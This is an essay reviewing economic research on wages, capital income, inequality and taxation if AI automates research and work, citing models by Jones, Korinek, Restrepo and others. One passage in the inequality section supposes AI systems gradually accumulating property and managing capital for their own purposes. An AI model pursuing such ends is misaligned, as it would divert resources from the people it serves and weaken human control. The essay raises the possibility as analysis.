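# Institutions that protect social welfare under a non-catastrophic intelligence explosion

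## What a non-catastrophic intelligence explosion is and how welfare is judged

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. It is non-catastrophic if humanity survives and AI does not seize control, but people could still fare badly. Most people live on wages, and if AI and robots become able to do essentially all economically valuable work, income may move from workers to whoever owns the machines. AI with that ability is transformative AI in a strict sense, though the term more often means any AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To keep welfare broad if income shifts this way, economists and others have proposed many institutions, from taxes and citizen-owned funds to limits on the pace of automation. Judging them requires some idea of how fast output could grow and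 a measure of how well a whole population fares.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. People would walk on the moon in mid-1929, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev over Cuba. But people and parliaments would not speed up with the technology. It would be as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

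MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They list other dangers too, such as a seizure of power by the people who control the most capable systems. Most of what could go wrong for ordinary people could still happen in a non-catastrophic intelligence explosion.

### From automated research to faster growth

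The calculation behind the accelerated decade starts with human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the compute (chips and data centres) available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. At those rates, the number of AI researchers that the world could run grows 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research effort while AI does little research, but once AI contributes as much as human researchers, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. The estimate depends on these trends continuing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power supply and other limits constrain them.

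*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the explosion as a loop with two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. A shortage of compute for experiments or data for training could slow the loop.

Whether such a loop speeds up or peters out depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth economists often write the production of ideas like this:

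Q̇ = q · R^λ · Q^φ

Here Q is the stock of ideas, Q̇ is the amount added each year, R is the resources that go into research, and q is a constant. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research. With those values, ideas grow at the rate qR/Q³, so each time the stock doubles, maintaining the same growth rate requires eight times the research resources. Under these conditions, a slowly growing population of human researchers can sustain steady progress but cannot produce an explosion.

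Now suppose research effort rises with the stock of ideas, in proportion to Q^a, because AI does the research and each advance makes more or better AI researchers available. The growth rate is then proportional to Q^(a−3). If a is below 3, growth slows as ideas accumulate. If a is above 3, each advance brings the next one sooner, and the stock of ideas in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, which growth theorists call a singularity. Energy and materials would run out first, so the singularity only marks the point where the model stops being a guide.

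Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition of this kind for an economy with many research sectors. Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in another, as when better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip design. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

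Five per cent is a very low threshold, and other researchers have questioned the assumptions behind results like this one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the model for treating AI labour as abundant. AI may be able to do a research task but still be too expensive to run in millions of copies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions a different assumption, that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Researchers can only work in parallel if somebody can divide the problem into useful parts and combine the results. Epoch AI still thinks an explosion in technology is probable once research is automated, but finds the usual empirical case for it weaker than it looks.

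Trammell and Korinek, who review the macroeconomics of AI that can do essentially all work, emphasize automating production rather than research. If machines can build more machines without human labour, growth rises dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

### Weak links

The main economic argument for a slower transformation comes from the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the computer all arrived in that time without visibly changing the trend. Desktop computer users now have about 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly,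 but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, the kind of task Jones calls a weak link.

How much they matter depends on how easily one task can stand in for another. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and no amount of one makes up for the lack of another. Suppose that AI makes a group of tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks account for a share s of GDP today. Jones and Tonetti show that output then rises by the factor

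(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by 2%. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be under 1%. They put all cognitive work at a third of GDP, and making it infinite would raise GDP by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple, and the gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about the value of σ and how long people will keep doing the remaining tasks.

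The model Jones built with Tonetti includes the feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas permit more automation. If automation continues as it has in US private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but not until about 2060, because the last weak-link tasks must be automated first. If people must always do 5% of tasks, unlimited output of everything else would multiply GDP by about 3.6 (with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of 0.3). Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

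This fits the earlier condition. Society funds research out of output, so if weak links hold output down, research effort cannot rise fast enough with the stock of ideas. If every weak link were removed, machine productivity would rise with roughly the fourth power of that stock in the slower of the two calibrations, which exceeds the threshold of 3. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The two groups mostly agree about the theory but differ over speed, which Jones and Tonetti base on past rates.

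Those past speeds are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines took over in which year, a step they call "heroic". In their baseline, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 percentage points. Their fast scenario also uses the computer industry's pace from before AI could do much research, and AI may well exceed that pace.

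Some weak links lie outside technology. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, notes that AI creates no new land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics take time to adapt.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

The loop has begun, as AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. Their leaders expect this to go much further soon. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI research will run with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen adds that readers should consider the source of such statements, and both companies sell AI.

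Nobody has yet measured whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves two questions to future work: where the threshold lies once economic feedback is included, and how much additional research yields when growth is off its steady path. It proposes surveys and field experiments inside the leading laboratories to estimate the main parameters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes a more practical approach, stating its conditions in terms of how fast automation is proceeding, which people can observe today. Earlier papers assumed full automation of AI research and examined the consequences. Observing the pace of automation requires data from inside the companies, so *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority.

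This evidence seems to support a very fast rise in AI capability much more strongly than a very fast rise in output. Output takes 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, 24 years at 10% and about nine years at 30%. Because it is unclear how fast output will grow, an institutional arrangement that works at only one of these speeds is a risky choice.

### Wages, profits and rent

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares. According to Jones and Tonetti, the capital share in US private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In their model, it eventually rises to 100% if machines come to do every task, falls towards zero if some tasks are never automated, and settles near 37% in an intermediate case.

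Capital income has two parts, the normal return and rent. The normal return is the minimum an investor must expect to earn before investing. Suppose an investor will build a data centre only if they expect it to earn 8 a year on every 100 invested, and it ends up earning 20. The normal return is 8. The other 12 is rent, which is income above what was needed for the activity to happen. Land yields rent because nobody had to produce it, and a monopoly yields rent because it can charge more than its costs require. A government can take some of the 12 without discouraging anyone from building, but cutting into the 8 probably will discourage them.

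### Measuring welfare

Social welfare is a measure of how well a whole population fares, and it depends on the distribution of income as well as the total. The usual reason is that income has diminishing value: an extra thousand dollars changes a poor person's life and barely registers with a billionaire. A simple way to build this in is to take the logarithm of each person's income and average over the population:

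W = (1/N) · Σ ln(yᵢ)

where N is the number of people and yᵢ is the income of person i. Under this measure a doubling of income counts the same for everybody, whether from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

In a society of 100 people who each earn 1, W starts at zero. Suppose output then grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If everyone shares it equally, each person has 10 and average log income rises by 2.30. If one person takes the whole gain, that person has 901, the rest still have 1, and average log income rises by 0.07. In this second case, a flat 10% tax on all income would raise 100, or 1 per person if divided equally. The other ninety-nine would each pay 0.1 and receive 1, leaving them with 1.9, and average log income would rise by about 0.70 instead of 0.07. The last column of the table below gives the income that would produce the same average log income if everyone had it.

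| Arrangement | Income of the 99 | Income of the one | Rise in average log income | Equally good equal income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 10 |
| One person takes all the gain | 1 | 901 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| 10% flat tax, shared equally | 1.9 | 811.9 | 0.70 | 2.02 |
| 50% flat tax, shared equally | 5.5 | 455.5 | 1.75 | 5.75 |

So on this measure, a tenfold boom that goes to one person is worth about as much as a 7% pay rise for everybody. With a tax that still leaves that person with over 800 times their original income, the boom is worth as much as doubling everybody's income. Jones makes the same point informally in slides from May 2026, saying that if AI changes everything, there will also be an enormous amount to redistribute.

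The example assumes that the tax does not shrink output, although the standard worry is that redistribution will do so. The 10% tax would fail to raise average log income only if it cut the winner's pre-tax income from 901 to about 35 or less.

The logarithm is only one way to value income, though. If a dollar is worth the same to everybody, the four rows are equally good, since total income is 1,000 in each. If a dollar's value falls faster with income than the logarithm implies, the concentrated boom rates even lower. When an income y is valued at −1/y, for instance, the boom is worth only as much as a 1% rise for everyone, and the 10% tax still raises that to 92%. The case for sharing requires an extra dollar to be worth less to richer people, but exactly how much less hardly affects it.

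Income is also an incomplete measure of welfare. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most cognitive work), output could rise while health, trust and people's control over their own lives decline. The price of a digital good could fall to nearly nothing while its benefit stayed immense. And if AI systems shape what people want, getting what they want is weaker evidence that people are doing well. Ruan would judge institutions by how much they build people's lasting capabilities to flourish. That seems a better description of what matters, but the theory has no equations or calibration, so we cannot yet use it to rank two tax rates. We can rank them by log income, as long as we keep in mind what it leaves out.

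### What markets and transfers can do

An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach such an allocation if there is no monopoly, unpriced harm to third parties or other market failure. Pareto efficiency does not guarantee maximum welfare, although people often take the theorem to mean that markets maximise it. Every row of the table is Pareto efficient, including the one in which ninety-nine people gain nothing, because any improvement for them would leave the winner with less.

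Conversely, by the second welfare theorem, if preferences and production are convex (roughly, people prefer mixtures to extremes and large producers have no cost advantage over small ones), competitive markets can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation, however equal, after some redistribution of what people start with. This supports the view that no new kind of institution is necessary if governments keep markets competitive, correct their failures, and tax and transfer. Rich countries already do all of this, and their systems might scale up as GDP grows.

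That recipe is a sensible place to start, but it depends mostly on the transfer. The theorem requires lump-sum transfers, whose size nobody can change by working less or moving money abroad, whereas real governments tax income and profits, which people can change. It also assumes a government able and willing to make the transfer. Its convexity assumption, which rules out cost advantages for large producers, is doubtful for AI in particular because a leading model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy.

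Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines what else the second welfare theorem requires once AI systems outstrip the institutions that are supposed to check them. The standard proof finds a set of prices that separates everything people would prefer from everything the economy can deliver. Perrier derives seven conditions that must hold for that step to certify the intended result. The first, already required by the standard proof, is that such prices exist. Three others matter mainly if AI systems count as agents with welfare of their own: a settled list of whose welfare counts, a stable rule for choosing among an AI system's conflicting preferences, and rules for systems that rewrite or copy themselves.

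The remaining three apply to human beings even if AI is only a tool. First, some rights, plausibly including the right to vote, have no cash equivalent, so a government has to protect them directly. Second, no one can be allowed to manipulate people's preferences between their receiving a transfer and spending it, because prices calculated for one set of preferences do not support the allocation under another. Third, officials must be able to tell the intended outcome from one that only looks like it in market data, which gets harder as the systems they inspect become more capable than they are.

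Perrier's result concerns only what the standard proof can guarantee, and Perrier leaves open that some other argument could support the same allocation. The result undermines the idea that a government can leave everything except the size of the transfer to the market. Taxing the winner in the table and paying the other ninety-nine could still help them.

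## Who gains if policy does not change

When an economy grows, the extra income tends to go to whoever owns the input that is hardest to get more of. That input has long been human labour, which is a large part of why wages have risen along with output. An intelligence explosion would make cognitive work plentiful, so another input would become the scarce one, and its owners would gain most unless taxes or ownership changed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses a small model to identify that input.

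### Scarce people or scarce machines

Output in the model needs physical capital and thinking work. Physical capital, K, covers buildings and equipment, including robots and the chips on which AI runs. Thinking work, S, comes from people, H, or from AI software, written AI in the formulas:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The exponents θ and ω determine the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − θ) in the first formula and 1/(1 − ω) in the second. Growiec and colleagues make θ negative, so physical capital and thinking work are complements. The value of ω depends on how capable AI is. People and AI are complements if ω is negative and substitutes if it is between 0 and 1.

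If each input earns roughly what it adds to output, the income of AI software relative to that of people is

((1 − β)/β) · (AI/H)^ω

The supply of AI grows much faster than the supply of human thinking, so the ratio of the two, AI/H, rises without limit. The outcome then depends on the sign of ω.

Suppose AI remains a tool that people have to direct, so that ω is negative. Software becomes so plentiful that one more unit of it adds almost nothing, and its share of income shrinks towards zero. People are still essential and still get paid. Physical capital accumulates in step with thinking work, and physical capital's share of income settles below one. Inequality rises for a while, because very few people own AI companies, and then drifts back towards its old level.

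In the partial case, AI does some essential tasks alone and only people can do the others. Workers crowd into these remaining tasks, which are Jones's weak links, and spending shifts toward them as everything else gets cheaper. Output rises far more than it does with AI as a tool, and the boom in AI income may last longer. But the income shares end up the same in both cases, because human work still limits the rest of production.

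Full automation removes that limit. With ω positive, people's share of the income from thinking work tends to zero. Thinking work can then grow as fast as software improves and spreads, and chips and robots become the bottleneck. The ratio of physical capital's income to the income from all thinking work is (α/(1 − α)) · (K/S)^θ, where K is physical capital and S is thinking work. Since θ is negative, this ratio grows without limit as S grows faster than K, and physical capital's share of income tends to one.

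As a numerical example of the transition, suppose that θ = −1, α = 0.4, people and physical capital stay fixed at 1 each, and one unit of AI does exactly the work of one unit of human labour, so S = H + AI.

| Units of AI | Output | Physical capital's share | AI software's share | People's share | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0.31 |
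| 2 | 1.67 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0.19 |
| 9 | 2.17 | 87% | 12% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 99 | 2.46 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.01 |

AI software's share rises to about 22% and then declines. It rises at first because the software takes over work that people used to be paid for. It declines later because there is more software than the machines can use, and its price falls faster than its quantity grows.

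That fading depends on software continuing to grow faster than hardware. I think this is likely, because a better algorithm can run on existing chips at once, but it isn't certain. If physical capital also grew tenfold in the fourth row, output would be 10, physical capital would keep its 40%, software would take 54% and people 6%. Growiec and colleagues assume at one point that physical capital and thinking work grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that assumption would give this result instead of theirs.

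AI software could also keep its share through monopoly. The economic model leaves out market power, but a company with the only good AI system could charge far more than a competitive price.

It hardly matters to workers whether income goes to the owners of software or of hardware, because the workers' share falls to almost nothing either way. People who own a lot of one also tend to own a lot of the other. Official statistics would mostly count both as capital income, but the difference matters for deciding what to tax.

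Full automation raises inequality because capital is spread less evenly than labour. Everyone has one brain, so thinking work is spread fairly evenly, but a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. As labour's share of income shrinks, the distribution of income comes to resemble the distribution of capital.

The model predicts the direction of changes but not their timing or size. It leaves out land and energy, and it assumes that households save enough to keep funding new machines. It also assumes that ownership of each input stays as unequal as it is now, though it may become more unequal.

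### A smaller share is not always a smaller wage

People's income in the table falls from 0.60 to almost nothing, but only because physical capital stays fixed. In the variant where capital also grows tenfold, their income stays at 0.60, though their share of all income falls from 60% to 6%.

How fast capital accumulates is central to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024). The paper divides work into very small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do only the tasks below a computation threshold, which rises over time, while people can do all of them.

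While the tasks that only humans can do could use more workers than there are, labour is scarce and earns more than a machine would. Once those tasks need fewer workers than there are, the surplus workers compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work, even though some tasks still need a human. In the simplest version, a unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour, and this fall happens when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the supply of capital and L is the supply of labour. With nine units of capital for every unit of labour, that fraction is 90%. More capital raises the fraction, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

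They simulate the race in four versions:

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output rise for ever at about the pace of the past century.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, growth is far faster than that, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If it takes only five years, growth is faster still, and wages collapse sooner.
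- If a big wave of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages collapse and later recover, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

I would stress the last case to anyone designing support for workers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also notes that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a better long-run result for wages. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing but is always finite. A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute that employing them saves. If replacing an accountant would use compute that could otherwise produce $80,000 of output a year, the accountant can earn $80,000. The paper finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI but stop rising with GDP. An individual's wage can still fall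 if AI becomes cheaper at that person's skill than at work in general.

Some work may never be automated in this model, because the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo calls this work supplementary and suggests the arts, hospitality and judging as possible examples. It does not keep wages high, because firms would automate it if its pay rose above the cost of the compute that could do it.

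Labour's share tends to zero because compute grows and the human population does not. Restrepo puts an upper limit on the share:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute here means the compute needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain. Eight billion brains would total roughly 10^26 to 10^28, so computing capacity would have to grow between a hundred thousand and ten million times before the limit fell to a half. If all compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate for AI, that would take about 13 to 18 years. The calculation is very rough, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to replicate a person's work, but it suggests that labour's share need not vanish as soon as AI can do every job.

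Korinek and Suh measure wages from a different starting point than Restrepo, which is why they find a collapse and he finds higher wages. In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's model, wages start at what workers could produce with no automation, rise while people do the scarce tasks, and return to the starting level at full automation. The collapse is the fall from the peak. Restrepo looks only at where the economy ends up compared with a distant past, but for somebody with a mortgage, the fall from the peak may matter more.

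### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed numbers for the next few years come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, which sells AI. The paper divides the US workforce into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of employment) and all others. In its model, AI can do only cognitive tasks, so workers who lose cognitive jobs have to find new work, often in the other occupations.

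Each scenario is a set of assumptions about how much work AI can do, how widely people use it, how much cheaper it makes each task, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, how many new tasks appear for people, and how hard it is to change occupation. All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI performs about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30% at the start of 2030. AI more than doubles productivity where people use it, nine-tenths of its use is automation, and no new cognitive tasks appear. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

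| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP* | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage* | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs* | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs* | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income* | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income* | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
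| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

*Compared with the same economy without AI, in which the labour share is 60% and unemployment is 3.8%.

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher than it would otherwise have been, but workers' total earnings are almost unchanged, so nearly all the growth goes to capital. The average wage rises by 9.7%, but it covers only people with jobs, and far fewer people have one. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and the other occupations gain about as much as the cognitive ones lose.

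The substantial scenario has the same pattern in a milder form, with GDP rising 8.3% and labour income 1.4%. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect AI to be able to do and how they expect people to use it, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was an 8.6% rise in GDP, close to that in the substantial scenario.

The gains are large enough to compensate the losers. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income where it would otherwise have been and still leave everyone else more than 20% ahead. The margin is smaller in another run, where AI replaces workers without making the work much cheaper and capital expands slowly. GDP rises by 7.2%, and holding cognitive workers' income steady would take 84% of the gain.

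The wage results depend heavily on how readily investors supply new capital, which nobody has measured. The main runs assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3%. Under that assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI. If supply increases by only 1%, the average wage is 9.2% lower, and if capital is available without limit at today's return, it is 30% higher. This is the same race between automation and capital accumulation that Korinek and Suh describe.

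The split between pay cuts and job losses is also uncertain. If cognitive wages adjust instantly, they fall by 42% and very few people lose their jobs. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up slightly higher than without AI, and 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed. In the first case, a government that looked only at the unemployment rate could miss most of the damage.

The model's largest omission is advanced robotics. Pay rises 33.6% for electricians, builders and similar workers because AI cannot do their work, and capable robots might erase that gain. The model also cannot produce the kind of intelligence explosion Davidson and colleagues describe, because research in the model does not make AI better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. The model also leaves out saving decisions, policy changes,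 and the chance that mass layoffs cut spending and cause more layoffs.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, reports outside economists' unresolved objections to the model. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario should be read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario already understates what the data show.

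I would not put much weight on any single figure in the table. The combination of fast growth and flat labour income seems more reliable, because it follows from replacing workers faster than the economy can add capital and move people to new jobs. The model does not track who owns what, so it does not show who receives the 81% rise in capital income.

### Why inequality might keep growing

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, starts from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the number of machines grows but the number of workers to run them does not, each machine earns less and each worker earns more, so the rich lower their own returns and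 raise everyone else's wages as they accumulate capital. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States, where it finds that capital does not easily replace labour.

Under full automation, accumulating capital no longer raises wages relative to profits, because machines that need no workers stay useful however many there are. Piketty's account would then be correct.

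Income and wealth are already very unequal in the US. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorer half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

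In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 would be $44.4 trillion, about $10.9 trillion more than without AI, and nearly all of the difference would be capital income. If people received this extra income in proportion to the shares they own, the top 1% would get about $5.9 trillion and the poorer half of the country about $0.1 trillion. The real split would be somewhat less extreme, because people own houses more evenly than shares and the government already taxes profits. But Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain very little from automation, since it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy. The largest gains may go to young private companies that most people cannot invest in. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

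If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at something like 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient would rise even higher than 0.95, because saving rates and returns will differ between people.

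Fast growth makes those differences matter much more. Suppose two families earn the same return, but one reinvests 90% of its income and the other 60%. At a return of 5% a year, the first family's wealth doubles relative to the second's in about 48 years. At 30%, it takes a little over nine years, so gaps that used to take generations to open could open within one childhood.

Today, new entrepreneurs sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes, and wages let people without an inheritance start saving. Neither route to wealth would help much once AI runs the new companies and labour earns a tiny share of income. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only remedy.

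### Does it have to go that far?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could substantially raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. Albrecht argues that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in every task or capital that keeps growing for ever relative to labour. Investors add capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Rapid progress raises the return they need, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a further 3%, new machines must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks the capital share could well stop at 60% or 70%.

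This is a good objection to treating the endpoint as certain, but it seems weaker for the decade of an intelligence explosion. Capital that earns 33% a year pays for itself in about three years, and an economy growing at 30% a year because robots build more robots has already met that threshold. The threshold matters more later, when land or energy runs short. Albrecht's claim about perfect replacement also goes too far. A worker whom a machine can replace perfectly still earns what the machine would cost, as in Restrepo's model, and labour's share of income vanishes only as the machines multiply.

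Even a 70% capital share would be bad for most people. If capital income were distributed like stock ownership, the top 1% would then receive 38% of all national income, before counting their wages. Policymakers have to deal with a concentration of income close to that whether or not the capital share ever reaches 100%.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their premises, but objects to the premises. Mowshowitz asks why human beings would still own the capital when AI systems would be better at investing it, and why anyone would respect property rights over fortunes of unlimited size. Mowshowitz also thinks that Albrecht misses the point by asking how well capital substitutes for labour in a world where it already has.

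AI could come to hold property legally and gradually, without the outright seizure of power that the non-catastrophic case excludes. Growiec and colleagues consider an economy in which AI systems manage a growing share of the capital for their own purposes. Measured inequality among people might even fall because so little of the growth would reach any of them, and a low Gini coefficient would not mean that people were benefiting.

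Mowshowitz also asks whether inequality is the right thing to worry about. Someone with a long, secure and very comfortable life may not be harmed if somebody else owns a galaxy. The logarithmic measure of welfare mostly supports this view. What happens to the poorest matters far more, and Mowshowitz says that people with neither valuable labour nor capital would die without some redistribution or charity. The amount needed would be small compared with total wealth. But Mowshowitz takes seriously the worry that the very rich would turn their wealth into political power, which might make even a small transfer hard to secure.

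### Would people still pay for people?

The most hopeful reply is that people will still want humans to do some jobs, even if machines can do them. They may prefer a human priest, judge, nurse or musician. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. Restrepo also doubts that many would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. On this view, the human touch is valuable, but enough compute can make up for its absence.

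The newsletter empiricrafting discusses Restrepo's paper and is more optimistic about timing, arguing that work tied to human company or to physical limits would probably keep labour's share above zero for centuries. One of its two hosts gives a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a hundred years after AGI than they are today. The other gives no number because the answer depends on the transition. Trammell and Patel would not necessarily disagree about wages. They count an economy as fully automated if capital is abundant and every human service has a close machine-made substitute, and they allow that people in such an economy might still work for very high pay.

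If machines make everything except human services, labour's share of income depends on how much of their income people spend on those services. If everyone spends all their income, including a quarter on human services, labour's share is 25%. Now suppose capital owners save 80% of their income, as they would need to do to build up the fortunes Trammell and Patel describe, and spend a quarter of the rest on human services. If workers still spend all their income, including a quarter on human services, labour's share falls to about 6%.

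The demand for human services depends partly on who has the money. A few very rich people can employ only so many musicians and nurses, and the more of their income they reinvest, the fewer they will hire. Spreading capital income more widely would also support wages, as long as the people who received it still wanted to buy each other's services.

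## Which taxes still work when labour earns little

Rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from wages and a smaller part from spending. If an intelligence explosion moves income from workers to the owners of machines, tax revenue falls relative to the size of the economy just as more people need support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes could replace those on wages. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, most output goes into building more AI, and human consumption becomes a small part of the economy.

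### The ceiling on wage taxes

A wage tax cannot raise more than workers earn, and it stops well short of that because people work less when they keep less of their pay. Let α be capital's share of output, and suppose that a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces hours worked by ε per cent. A tax at rate τ then shrinks the labour supply in proportion to (1 − τ)^ε. Output shrinks by less, in proportion to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)), because the machines are still there. Revenue is the tax rate times labour's share of output:

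R = τ · (1 − α) · Y₀ · (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

where Y₀ is output without the tax. A higher rate takes a larger slice of a smaller total. Revenue peaks when the rate is 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)), and at that point it comes to this share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, the ceiling falls from 46% of output to under 10% as capital's share rises from 40% to 90%.

| Capital share | Wage tax rate that raises most | Revenue at that rate, share of output | Revenue from a 30% wage tax |
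|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% | 18% |
| 55% | 82% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% | 9% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 3% |

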